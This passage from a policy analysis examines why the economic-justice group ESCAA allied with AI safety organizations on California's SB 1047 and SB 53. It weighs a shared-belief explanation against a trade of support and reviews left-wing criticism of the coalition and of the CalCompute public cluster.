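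Paul Sabatier's advocacy coalition framework, developed in the 1980s, explains lasting alliances by shared beliefs. Partners agree on the main problem and the kind of action it needs. They may disagree about details, which they give up first when they have to compromise.

The two theories predict different behavior. Partners in a trade would mainly defend their own provisions and accept cuts to the rest, while partners with shared beliefs would explain the problem in similar ways and keep working together after the bill passes.

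Several facts suggest a trade. The sponsors' letters on SB 1047 focused on different provisions, and ESCAA celebrated SB 53 without complaining about the lost audits. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* guesses that someone made a deal and jokes that Economic Security Project Action "isn't part of our conspiracy," meaning the safety movement.

Calvin's account suggests that if there was a deal, Wiener most likely arranged it. According to Calvin, Wiener published his outline, looked for organizations to help turn it into full legislation, and contacted all three future co-sponsors. The groups then worked out the technical details. If so, ESCAA and the safety groups may never have bargained with each other directly. Each could have supported Wiener's bill because it contained something they wanted.

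Other evidence points to a shared belief that AI companies will not regulate themselves adequately. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Calvin described AI safety as a collective action problem, in which companies left to themselves will put making money and releasing products quickly ahead of investing enough in safety. Olle had made much the same point that June in the release from Economic Security Project Action, saying the industry could not be relied on to regulate itself and would not put the public interest above its profits.

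Safety researchers had also written about concentration. Assembly committee staff cited the *International AI Safety Report*, led by Yoshua Bengio, which lists market concentration and single points of failure among the risks of advanced AI. Staff added that the dominance of a few companies compounds many of the other dangers. Their analysis did not attribute either point to ESCAA. Encode and the Secure AI Project also remained partners in the campaign for CalCompute after SB 53 passed, when they would have had no reason to stay if they had only been trading support.

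Both sides thought that AI companies would not restrain themselves without a law, but they did not share a view of how large those companies should be, and no safety group is known to have sponsored ESCAA's antitrust bills. The most likely explanation is therefore that the two sides agreed on why the companies needed rules and also traded support over what else the bill should contain. This is an inference, since none of the sponsors has publicly described a trade.

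Robin Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017), a study of lobbying on American social policy, argues that advocates for low-income people can gain influence by working with groups unlike their own, because a varied coalition signals broad support to legislators. ESCAA might have expected this benefit from such partners. The signal had limits for SB 1047, which had varied sponsors from the first day but still met growing opposition once the industry took the bill seriously.

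### Distrust on the left

Direct attacks from the left on ESCAA's choice of partners are hard to find, but distrust of the safety movement was more common. The Astral Codex Ten author wrote that socialists used to accuse people like him of serving technology companies by exaggerating how powerful AI would become. On that view, ESCAA had given progressive backing to a form of advertising for those companies.

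He argued that the fight over SB 1047 disproved the accusation, because safety advocates had opposed some of the richest companies and investors in the country. That reasonably answers the charge that they worked for the industry as a whole, but it is less convincing as a defense of every ally, since Musk owned an AI company and also supported the bill.

Some left-wing writers accepted the alliance. A Jacobin article described the conflict over AI as "capitalism versus humanity", with companies on one side and civil society groups on the other. Its writer, Garrison Lovely, was part of effective altruism, a movement with close ties to AI safety, so the article is limited evidence that the wider left had changed its mind.

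Nathan Robinson, editor of the socialist magazine Current Affairs, is a better example. He had dismissed many claims about AI as hype, partly because they came from people who had also oversold cryptocurrency. After using the systems, he decided they were powerful and dangerous, and he objected, much as ESCAA does, that institutions outside public control were creating the risk.

A second criticism was that the bills left out other harms. Lofgren, a Democrat, said SB 1047 neglected misinformation, discrimination and job losses. Wiener acknowledged the gap when he told Frazier and colleagues that people also worry about algorithmic discrimination, chatbots that harm children and the rapid loss of jobs, while his legislation dealt with catastrophic risk. ESCAA's price-fixing and antitrust bills partly answer the criticism, but they don't cover most of the harms that either Lofgren or Wiener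 listed.

The host of *Will Newsom Veto the AI Safety Bill?* compared CalCompute to a public library but asked whether more computing power is "really what we want right now". A critic who thinks the AI industry is growing too fast or using too much electricity could see a public cluster as one more data center. ESCAA said in its statement on the signing that Californians would use the cluster to work on urgent public problems. Whether that satisfies the critic depends on who gets to use it, which SB 53 leaves for the consortium to propose.
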